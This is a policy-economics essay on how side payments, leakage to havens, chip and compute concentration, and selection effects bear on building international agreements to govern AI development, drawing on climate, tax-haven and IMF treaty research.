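For a severe problem, where emissions should ideally fall from 100 to 10, they fall to 73.3 without payments and only to 96.4 with them. The three payers ask each outsider to cut by just 3.6% because they count only the harm to themselves and to the country they are paying. Without payments, 54 countries join and each cuts by almost half.

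Hoel and Schneider assume that payments leave the embarrassment of staying out unchanged, but they note that an official scheme for paying outsiders could make staying out more respectable, which would reduce membership further. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008) argue in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* that Hoel and Schneider's result depends critically on how they specify this cost. Without any such pressure, the agreement would be small even without payments, so payments could do little to shrink it.

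Payments are therefore most dangerous where governments would join for other reasons. Pressure from voters or allies could plausibly lead many middle-income and rich democracies to adopt AI safety rules without a reward, and some could help fund the rewards for others. An offer open to latecomers gives each of these governments a reason to wait and be paid instead. Most of the AI proposals pay members rather than outsiders, which removes the simplest form of the problem. But the problem returns if the payer improves its offer for governments that hold out, because those that signed early will have accepted worse terms.

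### Who can afford to buy cooperation?

Identical countries have no particular reason to divide into payers and recipients. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge studied the case of two types of country, where members can make transfers to one another. With transfers, an agreement can hold if the members who gain from staying can compensate those who would gain by leaving and still keep some of their gain.

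When countries differ in the cost of cutting emissions, the only stable agreement with transfers consists of two countries, one of each type. Differences in how much countries suffer from emissions can support a much larger agreement. Suppose one country suffers five times as much from each unit of emissions as each of the others. The model's formulas then give the following amounts.

| Partners | What the badly affected country gains by staying in | What each partner would gain by leaving | Total the partners need |
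|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 48 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 70.5 | 21.5 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 92 | 28 | 112 |

The badly affected country can afford to pay at most three partners. A fourth would need 28, and the payment to each of the first three would rise from 21.5 to 28, because a larger agreement requires deeper cuts from every member, which makes leaving more tempting.

More unequal stakes support larger agreements. To keep nine partners in an agreement, a single buyer must suffer more than fifteen times as much as they do. Two buyers with eight partners must each suffer about 130 times as much, because each would be tempted to leave and let the other pay. Three or more buyers cannot stay together. A large agreement of this sort therefore needs one or two governments that care far more than everyone else.

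Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge also describe a later model by Barrett in which the differences between countries are so large that some would never join unpaid. Paying those countries gives no unpaid member a reason to leave, so side payments can raise cooperation greatly. For an AI agreement, this implies that a payment does least damage when it goes to governments that everyone already knows would stay out without it.

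Transfers also help in simulations with more realistic differences between countries. *Optimal Transfers and Participation Decisions in International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus, 2005) compares several ways of sharing the gains in a model of the world economy and climate. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge report that transfers made a clear difference in these simulations, but that the outcome varied a lot with the sharing rule. Researchers can estimate climate damage to each region, but nobody has comparable estimates of what each government stands to lose from badly supervised AI.

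### When a rival's gain is your loss

In all these models an outsider benefits when others join, but a government outside an agreement can also lose from their joining. If the reward for joining is advanced chips, it may care less about getting them than about its regional rival getting them first.

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyses the sale of an object that harms the other potential buyers when one of them owns it. Suppose a seller has one weapon and two countries might buy it. Each values owning it at 4 and would lose 10 if the other owned it. In an ordinary sale, one of them would pay up to 14, which is 4 to own the weapon and 10 to keep it from the other. The seller can make more by telling each country that, unless it pays 10, the other will get the weapon. Both pay, so the seller collects 20 and keeps the weapon.

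"How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons" (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) shows that the seller's best scheme takes money even from countries that receive nothing, and that the seller should not sell if the harm to non-buyers is large enough compared with the value to the buyer. A country's outside option, meaning what it gets if it refuses, depends on how the seller responds, so the seller partly chooses it.

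A payer that controls chips has some of the same power. Each government that joins and receives chips makes staying out worse for its rivals, so later members may need smaller payments than earlier ones, or none. This saves the payer money, but two rivals that accept the rules mainly to stop each other from getting ahead could both end up worse off than if nobody had made an offer. Governments that join for this reason also have a strong incentive to use their chips for the competition that the agreement is supposed to restrain.

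The threat also has to be believable. A payer that wants to reduce AI risk would undermine its own aim by sending powerful chips to a government with poor oversight just because the neighbour refused to sign. It can more credibly promise to supply whichever of the two complies.

### The last haven gains the most

Some outsiders gain when others join because the restricted business moves to them. This movement, called *leakage*, is worse for an agreement than ordinary free riding because the outsider benefits from members' compliance and also offsets part of its effect.

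*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2012) examines a campaign that closes havens one after another. Havens compete for the same customers, which keeps their fees low. Each closure removes a competitor, so the remaining havens earn more and become more reluctant to give up the business. In an invented example, five havens earn 0.4 each, four earn 1 each, three earn 2 each, two earn 4 each, and a sole survivor earns 10.

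A payer that buys out the five havens one at a time, matching each one's current profit, spends 0.4 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 10 = 17.4. The total could be higher if the first havens foresee what the last one will get, because each would then rather be last. If the payer instead makes one offer that takes effect only when all five accept, a haven that refuses still earns only 0.4, so the payer can close all five for little more than 2. Elsayyad and Konrad therefore found a simultaneous agreement cheaper than a gradual one, and warned that a gradual campaign might never finish. They also found that closing only some of the havens can leave the high-tax countries worse off, because the remaining havens face less competition.

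A real campaign against havens was already under way by then. In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened sanctions against tax havens that refused to exchange bank information. A haven could stay off the international blacklist by signing at least twelve bilateral treaties, each requiring it to give information about a suspected tax evader on request. Havens signed more than 300 such treaties by the end of that year.

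Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, measured how deposits in havens changed after countries signed treaties. They obtained quarterly data on the deposits that residents of each country held in each major haven from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from banks around the world. They could then see, for example, how French deposits in Switzerland changed after the two countries signed a treaty, compared with deposits between pairs of countries that had not signed one.

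A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%. But savers brought little of this money home. They moved deposits to havens that had no treaty with their own country, so havens with many treaties lost business to those with few. Total deposits in havens were about the same two years into the crackdown as at its start. The statistics record a deposit under the country of its immediate owner, so some of the measured fall may also reflect savers who put a shell company between themselves and their account.

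The requirement to sign twelve treaties probably made this worse. A haven could satisfy it by choosing partners whose residents had little money there, including other havens. The group making the threats counted signatures when it should have looked at what the treaties covered, and a payer can make the same mistake.

Governments then replaced information on request with automatic exchange. Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks in participating jurisdictions report foreign customers' accounts each year, and tax authorities pass the data to the customers' home countries. The first exchanges began in 2017, and around 100 jurisdictions had taken part by the following year. The standard therefore came much closer to the simultaneous agreement that Elsayyad and Konrad recommended.

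The Common Reporting Standard achieved far more than the 2009 treaties had. *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres* (O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, 2019) associated automatic exchange with a fall of about 22% in the deposits that foreigners held in these centres. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) estimated a smaller fall of a little more than a tenth. It also found signs that deposits were moving to the United States, which has its own reporting law but has not joined the standard. The United States, the largest outsider, therefore seems to have gained from other jurisdictions' decisions to join.

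AI development resembles offshore banking in that a developer can rent computing power in another country without moving its staff there. Customers who face restrictions at home already do this through overseas data centres. But an AI haven also needs chips, electricity and buildings, whereas a bank can accept more deposits almost without limit, so leakage should be slower than in banking. Buying out the last haven would be very expensive if a rival supplier could equip it.

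### When members attract members

Each new member can also make the next one more willing to join. This happens when the main benefit of membership goes only to members and grows with their number, as with a shared technical standard or access to a common market.

Suppose ten countries can join an agreement. Compliance costs each member 6, and each member gains 1 in market access from every other member. No country wants to join alone. But once six are in, a seventh gets 6 in market access, which covers its cost, and the remaining three would then gain by joining. With all ten in, each member is 3 better off than if it left. A payer could start the process by giving the first country 6, the second 5, and so on down to 1 for the sixth, a total of 21. The last four would need nothing. Rewarding early joiners is sensible here, and later members have no reason to resent it because they benefit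 from a market that already exists.

The example has two stable outcomes, one with no members and one with ten. Hoel and Schneider's model can also have two stable outcomes, a partial agreement and a complete one, if the pressure on outsiders rises steeply enough as membership grows. Which one countries reach depends on whether membership gets past the point where joining becomes worthwhile.

Under the mutual certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, each new member makes joining more attractive to the next, because each additional certified state adds a market for members' AI products and closes one to outsiders. The scheme would probably work best on medium-sized exporters. The United States and China would lose less by staying out because they have large domestic markets, and their absence would make membership less valuable to everyone else.

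Carraro and Siniscalco suggest a similar approach in their 1997 review. Countries could tie an environmental agreement to cooperation on technology, as long as the technology does not spread easily to non-members. But members that share a better technology have an advantage over the rest of the world that shrinks as more countries join. Beyond some number, the existing members would rather keep newcomers out. If an agreement offered privileged access to AI models, early members might well object to admitting the very competitors whose development it needs to cover.

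Whether a country joins can depend as much on who has already joined as on how many have. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) models four countries that join or leave an agreement one at a time. Pollution harms countries 1, 2 and 3 but not country 4. If countries can leave freely, every path ends with an agreement between two of the three vulnerable countries. Country 3 will not join countries 1 and 2, because its payoff would fall from 2.557 to 2.414. But if country 4 is already in the agreement with them, country 3 joins, because its payoff rises from 3.333 to 3.412.

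Country 4 is hard to keep in a full agreement because it has no interest in the problem and would gain 1.424 by leaving. Grabisch and colleagues found that a penalty of at least that size for leaving makes full membership stable. They suggest that the penalty could also represent a payment to country 4 for staying, because its presence encourages others to join. The other three countries could afford this payment, since together they gain about 3 from country 4's membership. Even so, the example reaches full membership only on the paths where country 4 joins first, which are about 19% of the total. On all the others, two vulnerable countries form an agreement and no other country wants to join.

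This reverses the usual sequence of a voluntary agreement, in which the most concerned governments start and hope the reluctant ones will follow. The example uses only four countries and particular numbers, so the 19% doesn't generalize. But it shows that an agreement among willing governments can be stable without leading to a wider one.

Even unlimited transfers may not lead to an agreement that covers every country. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) studied a process in which groups of countries can sign agreements inside larger agreements and divide the gains as they like. Heitzig proved that an agreement covering everyone is never dissolved once it forms. It is certain to form when there are only three countries, or when disputes over dividing the gains are small compared with the gains themselves. Heitzig leaves open whether a larger group with larger disputes might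 keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever. A country that sells permits in a partial carbon market may earn more while a competing seller is outside. A government that sells chips or cloud computing to the other members of an AI agreement could have the same reason to prefer that a rival supplier never joins.

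## Which jurisdictions matter for AI risk, and what could they be offered?

Real jurisdictions differ far more than the countries in these models, which are nearly alike. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The US share is still rising, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has a larger share of the world's AI chips (about 18%) than of its compute because export controls leave it with weaker chips.

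All other countries share the remaining 18%. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would cover more than four fifths of the world's AI compute, while one signed by all the other 191 members of the United Nations would cover less than a fifth.

Frontier development is even more concentrated. Poleg charted Epoch AI's database of notable models and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), estimates that the leading US developers are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts and have about seven times the compute. Many rich democracies have very little compute. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing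 power than one Amazon site in Indiana.

A data centre's location is only a rough guide to who controls its compute, because customers can rent it from abroad. Five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and some of it is overseas. The US government can regulate these companies wherever they operate, so a host country adds less to an agreement if they own its data centres than if local owners do.

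Chip production is concentrated in different places. US companies design nearly all the AI chips in use, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The machines that etch the finest circuits come only from ASML in the Netherlands. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. South Korea has no major publicly known AI data centre in operation, so it would look unimportant if jurisdictions were judged by compute alone, but an agreement that relies on controlling chips could fail if South Korea refused to cooperate.

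### What could move each kind of jurisdiction?

| Role | Examples | What it would give up | Outside option | What could move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | United States, China | Its lead, or its chance of catching up | Keep racing | Proof that the other is holding back; for China, also chips |
| Equipment supplier | Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea | Sales to non-members | Sell to anyone its allies tolerate | Money for lost sales; security guarantees |
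| Capital-rich host | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | A free choice of tenants and uses | Buy chips commercially | Chips, delivered quickly |
| Possible haven | Malaysia, Singapore | Customers avoiding rules elsewhere | Keep those customers while it can get chips | Chips, and the threat of losing them |
| Little AI activity | Most countries | A possible future industry; the cost of monitoring | Cheap open models | Money and technical help |

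Some jurisdictions have more than one role, and a host can become a haven simply by changing its tenants.

Chips would give the United States almost no incentive to join, because its companies design them and its government decides who may buy them. Money would be little better, since the largest US technology companies are spending about $670 billion on compute this year. The offer would have to be something the United States cannot buy, such as restraint by China.

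China could use more chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese developers as short of compute, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But China already gets many foreign chips without signing any AI agreement. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began reviewing some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions published in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of the year, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026).

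Smugglers also supply chips to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. All of this improves China's outside option. A payer that hopes to trade chips for restraint weakens its offer whenever it sells chips without asking for restraint in return. The Chinese government would also have good reason to discount a promise of chips that a later US president could withdraw.

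Supplier jurisdictions would mostly lose sales by joining, and their companies' accounts show roughly what a lost customer was worth. That makes them easier to compensate than a government that fears losing a race. South Korea's cooperation would be especially valuable, since Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Taiwan cares more about its security than about compensation. It would also be awkward to include in any agreement led by the United States and China, because China does not accept that Taiwan can sign treaties as a state.

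The Gulf states have money and energy, so they want chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centres and found that speed matters more than subsidies or cheap electricity. In their model, a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt US facility more than $500 million over its life. If losses grow in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion. A promise of quick export licences could therefore be worth billions to a host and cost the payer almost nothing. The payer could attach safety conditions, although every month spent checking them would make the offer less valuable.

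The United States already treats several countries as possible havens. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for buyers with US headquarters. Licensing also covers data centres anywhere that use such chips to provide significant compute to Chinese companies. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This doesn't show that the Malaysian government wanted the trade, since it may lack the inspectors to stop it.

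A haven that lost US chips could not easily replace them, because China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for export (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). Chip access is therefore a strong inducement for these countries at present. So far, though, the United States is using it to keep Chinese companies out rather than to get the hosts to supervise dangerous AI development.

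Most other governments have little to give up and little to offer beyond a promise not to become havens later. Privileged access to models probably won't sway them much. At least 16 companies outside China offer the latest model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, attributes the rapid spread of such models to permissive licences and low prices. Chinese models have trailed US ones by seven months on average, according to TIME, so access to the best US model would put a government about seven months ahead of what it could get anyway. Help with the cost of monitoring may be worth more to it.

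### What would the leader need?

The United States has the strongest outside option, because it could refuse an agreement and try to win. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this choice as a game between two powers. The guarantees in the title are processors attached to AI chips that would let each power check what the other is doing with its chips. The model has four quantities:

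- *U(C)* is the value to each power of an agreement that both keep, set at 1.
- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If it is 2, a power values winning twice as much as the agreement.
- *P(doom)* is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both.
- *P(W | D)* is the probability that a power wins if it defects, meaning that it races instead of cooperating, and there is no catastrophe.

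Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A power therefore prefers the agreement if

*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W | D)* < *U(C)*

Aarne and Petrie treat 1.5 as a reasonable value for *U(W)* and 10% for *P(doom)*. With these values, a power prefers the agreement if its chance of winning is below 74%. If the leader has an 80% chance, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1, so the leader stays out. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or valued winning at less than about 1.39. Aarne and Petrie are therefore right that even a leader this far ahead might sign, but at their example values it would need an extra incentive.

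They suggest that the laggard could offer concessions that make the agreement worth more to the leader. The laggard's chance of winning is 20%, so racing is worth only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to it, and an equal agreement would leave it 0.73 better off. If the leader gains as much from a concession as the laggard loses by making it, a concession worth between 0.08 and 0.73 makes both prefer the agreement. The next table keeps the leader's chance of winning at 80% and varies the other values.

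| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Racing is worth, to the leader | Racing is worth, to the laggard | Concession the leader needs | Most the laggard would concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | None | 0.76 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.16 | 0.54 | 1.16 | 0.46 |

No concession works in the last row, because the agreement is worth 2 to the two powers together and the race is worth 2.7. Aarne and Petrie note that *U(W)* could be from 2 to 10 if states value extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount. If *U(W)* is 3, a bargain is possible only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds a third.

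The powers may also disagree about who is winning. In the third row, a laggard that believes it has an even chance values racing at 0.9 and will concede at most 0.1, far less than the 0.44 the leader wants. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the concession needed in the first row would rise from 0.08 to about 0.13, and the laggard would give at most 0.51. A deal would still be possible, but the range of acceptable concessions would be narrower.

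Here the weaker power makes the side payment to the stronger one, the reverse of most AI proposals. For example, China might accept a smaller share of the permitted compute than the United States, or more inspections. But any Chinese government would find it hard to sign a treaty that openly gave it second place.

A treaty might not need to state this openly. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main US advantage is having about nine times China's compute, since theft or copying could erase a research lead of a few months. If an agreement limited the development of new models but let countries run existing ones freely, the United States could still run about nine times as much AI as China. That would make the agreement worth more than 1 to the leader without an explicit concession. But the compute advantage also raises the value of refusing, because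 it improves the US chance of winning a race.

### Is a coalition of chip holders enough?

An agreement might not need every jurisdiction if its members control what dangerous AI development requires. Defending the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, their team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a coalition that controlled chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could stop development elsewhere.

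If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, it could deny outsiders new chips and the equipment to make them, and outsiders' stockpiles would not last. Outsiders could not rent members' chips remotely either, because those chips would be in monitored data centres. Laws against assisting banned research would also apply to members' citizens abroad. If an outsider still pressed ahead, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

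Recruiting only the jurisdictions with large data centres would greatly ease the adverse selection problem, because the coalition would not have to pay dozens of other governments to join. But it would have to recruit the most difficult members first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries halted but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A "sufficient" coalition must therefore be able to persuade or force outsiders to comply.

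An agreement without China would not be sufficient. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, then 6,600 of them, or 1% of the median estimate of smuggled chips, could pass the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in under five days. Export controls have made Chinese developers slower and poorer, but they have not come close to preventing China from training a dangerous model.

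China cannot yet equip a rival coalition with AI chips, so its chip industry weakens the argument less than its sales suggest. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that domestic suppliers now have more than half of China's market. But their chips are much weaker than the best foreign ones, and Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest US site.

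A small share of a fast-growing market can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the compute sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If Nvidia grew at that rate and Huawei's output fell from 4% to 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, Huawei would still make about 50% more compute than it does now. It would be further behind in the race, but it would have more compute for a dangerous training run.

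Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a harder problem. A coalition cannot recall copies that people already have. It can limit how widely outsiders use them, because running a model for millions of customers takes many chips, and Bresnick notes that much of the foreign use of Chinese models relies on US hardware. This gives some protection against an outsider building a huge AI workforce, but almost none against a criminal group that needs one copy and a few chips to plan a cyberattack. The coalition argument is thus much stronger for preventing superintelligence than for preventing misuse, and even for superintelligence it requires China to stop its developers from releasing more capable models.

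The most serious long-term objection is that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability is falling. Under the same assumption about speed, the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to perform 10^22. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds every year, then after a little more than four years, 10^22 operations would achieve what 10^24 does today, and anyone with 16 H100s could perform them in 18 days.

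There are signs of such progress. Stanford HAI reports that the small open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches the much larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, though a model's size only partly determines how much compute its training takes. Chinese developers also stay within months of the frontier on a fraction of the compute. This may be partly due to distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. A halt would cut off the supply of stronger models to copy, and a country with a few thousand chips is in a far weaker position than China. MIRI concedes that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but expects this to take many years.

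The proposed treaty would let its technical body tighten the limits quickly as methods improve. Tighter limits would cover more data centres in more countries, including countries that had nothing to give up when the agreement began. A coalition of a few chip holders might therefore be enough at first but need many more members within a decade, and those new members would know how much their consent was worth to the coalition.

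## Do treaties change their members or only sort them?

Suppose such a coalition exists, and its inspectors report that members' developers followed the rules in 97% of large training runs. The agreement may be working very well, or the governments that signed may be the ones that meant to supervise training anyway, as one would expect from the joining condition. We cannot tell which from the compliance rate, because nobody can observe what a member government would have done if it had not joined. An evaluator who credits the treaty with a difference that existed before anyone signed is making an error called *selection bias*.

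Scholars of international law argued about this in the 1990s. The "managerial school" noticed that states keep most of their treaty commitments even though other states rarely punish violations. They inferred that violations mostly come from vague wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control, and that advice and technical help work better than sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that the compliance record could not support these conclusions.

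They imagined a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. Governments choose treaties in much the same way, and seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

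### Easy treaties and hard ones

A treaty's *depth* is the counterpart of a piece's difficulty. Downs and colleagues define it as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating depth from the policies in force at signing, or from the trend in the years before. Both are crude guides, and probably cruder for AI than for tariffs, because AI policy can change a lot while a treaty is being negotiated.

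Full compliance with a shallow treaty can say little about whether the treaty changed its members' behaviour. SALT II, a US–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, limited missile launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Both sides could have complied fully while carrying out much the same weapons programmes they had planned. An AI agreement that capped training runs just above the largest size anyone intended to attempt would likewise achieve full compliance without changing anyone's plans.

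Downs and colleagues used a model of two countries with 100% tariffs to show why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. The countries agree to cut their tariffs equally. A country that cheats keeps its own tariff high while benefiting from the other's lower one, until the other country retaliates by raising its tariff again for some number of periods. As the agreed cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from mutual compliance, so the retaliation has to last longer to deter cheating.

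At an interest rate of about 5%, sustaining a 5% tariff cut takes two periods of punishment, and even endless punishment can sustain a cut of at most about 37%. A country that loses the treaty forever gives up 19 times what the treaty brings it in one period, but if the cut is larger than 37%, one period of cheating brings it more than that. A treaty with weak penalties can therefore have an excellent compliance record if it requires very little.

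History offers some support. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was very ambitious and had no effective penalties, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than Japan had announced. Rules against oil pollution from tankers did badly for more than twenty years, with discharges at least three times the legal limit and sometimes thirty times. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate, at a cost to the owner of about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. (Inspectors could also check a tank far more easily than a discharge at sea, so the penalty may not deserve all the credit.)

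Downs and colleagues suggest that one way to deepen an agreement is to admit only states that will seldom be tempted to break it. They leave open whether governments must choose between depth and wide membership. Restricting membership makes sense for trade, because a few committed free traders can gain a good deal from one another. It makes much less sense for AI, where the governments most tempted to break the rules may be the reason for having an agreement.

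### The dispute over Article VIII

The best-known attempt to separate selection from effect concerns a promise about foreign exchange. A government that accepts Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty promises not to restrict payments for imports, interest and other current transactions, so a company with a foreign bill can buy the currency to pay it. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF gives no direct reward for it. The IMF publishes data on restrictions by all its members, whether or not they have accepted the article.

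In data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, governments that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for those that had not. Researchers disagree about how much of this raw gap of 50 percentage points the treaty caused.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared signatories with non-signatories in similar economic circumstances, allowing for factors such as growth, trade shocks and how long ago each country had last imposed restrictions. In the main estimate, a non-signatory had an 87% chance of restricting payments, compared with 69% for an otherwise identical signatory. The difference peaked at 27 percentage points two years after a country had lifted its restrictions and had almost vanished by the sixth year. Simmons's explanation was that a government that has signed risks more damage to its reputation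 with investors if it breaks its word, especially when it has only recently opened up.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) used the same data to examine what governments did before they signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. In those years they already behaved like signatories, once von Stein allowed for their economic conditions. This is to be expected, since the IMF usually urged governments to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Comparing signatories with other governments therefore mixes any effect of signing with differences that existed beforehand.

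Controlling for economic conditions does not solve the problem if signatories also differ in unmeasured ways, such as their leaders' belief in open markets. In rough outline, Von Stein's correction first uses economic and political data to predict which governments will sign. If governments that sign despite a low predicted probability also restrict payments less often than their circumstances would suggest, an unmeasured trait probably explains both. The method estimates the strength of this link and subtracts its contribution from the treaty's apparent effect.

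The link was strong among signatories. After the correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had opened up. From the second year on, the corrected reduction was almost zero, compared with an uncorrected estimate of 23 points. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly works as a screen. Becoming eligible takes enough political effort to deter governments that do not intend to comply, so investors can infer something about a government's intentions from its signature, even if signing does not constrain it.

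### Can a treaty do both?

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, which argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members. If governments suffer for breaking a promise, only those that expect to keep it will make it, so a treaty that binds its members should also screen them. They added that the treaty may have caused the fall in restrictions before signing, if governments removed them so they could sign.

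This second point is harder to accept for Article VIII. Von Stein had noted that restrictions were rarest in the year of signing and became somewhat more common afterwards, which is odd behaviour for a government trying to build a reputation. But the general point matters for AI, because a government might pass a safety law to qualify for chips, and an evaluator who measured change from the date of signing would then miss most of the agreement's effect.

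Simmons and Hopkins also criticized the correction itself. It assumes that the unmeasured influences on signing and on restrictions follow a particular bell-shaped pattern, which nobody can check. To rely less on this assumption, a researcher needs a factor that affects whether a country signs but does not otherwise affect its restrictions, and von Stein had not justified one. The model of signing also included a marker for every year after a country had signed. Because this marker identifies signatories perfectly, the standard calculation has no valid solution, although some software still prints an answer.

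Their most damaging finding was that selection explained little of the disagreement. For countries one year past their last restriction, a small change in the regression formula lowered the estimate from 26 points to 22. Adopting von Stein's treatment of the time since the last restriction would have lowered it to about 12, even without correcting for selection. When they removed only the selection correction from von Stein's model, the estimate rose from 13 points to just 16. This weakens von Stein's conclusion but does little to strengthen the original study, because a defensible choice about how to treat time cuts the estimated effect roughly in half.

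Simmons and Hopkins preferred *matching*, in which a researcher pairs each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. They followed 66 countries from four years before signing to one year after. For 42 to 47 of them, depending on how gaps in the data were filled, they found a partner with the same record of restrictions and a similar estimated chance of signing. The pairs were also alike in their openness to foreign capital and their membership of the world trade system, which they used as rough measures of political will. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their partners to restrict payments (95% confidence interval 4 to 43).

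This is decent evidence that Article VIII had an effect, though the interval is very wide and matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured. The estimate also applies to the matched countries, which still had most of the change ahead of them. In one of the matched samples, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% before they signed, whereas among all signatories it fell to 31%. Both sides may therefore be partly right, since the treaty may have mainly certified governments that had already reformed and pushed the others to reform.

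Another test for constraint is what happens when a government's preferences change after it has signed. If a treaty only sorts governments, its apparent effect should disappear when a party with different views takes office. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren 2009) studied Article VIII countries where power had shifted from right to left. The treaty's effect was smaller after such a shift but still significant, which is difficult to explain by sorting alone. This is encouraging for AI agreements, since most would have to survive several elections.

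### Reading preferences from other treaties

*Guest Post by Yon Lupu* describes a later method, published in 2013, that estimates a government's willingness to join one treaty from its decisions about many others. Political scientists use the same technique to place members of the US Congress on a political scale based on their votes. With these estimates, a researcher can compare treaty members with non-members that were about equally likely to join.

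Lupu applied this method to three human rights treaties. Joining the convention on discrimination against women appears to have led to significant improvements in women's political, economic and social rights. Joining the convention against torture or the covenant on civil and political rights had no significant effect on violent abuses such as torture and extrajudicial killing. Whether treaties change their members therefore seems to vary from treaty to treaty. There are too few binding AI treaties to infer much about governments' preferences from them, but an evaluator could use governments' records on arms control, export controls and data protection instead.

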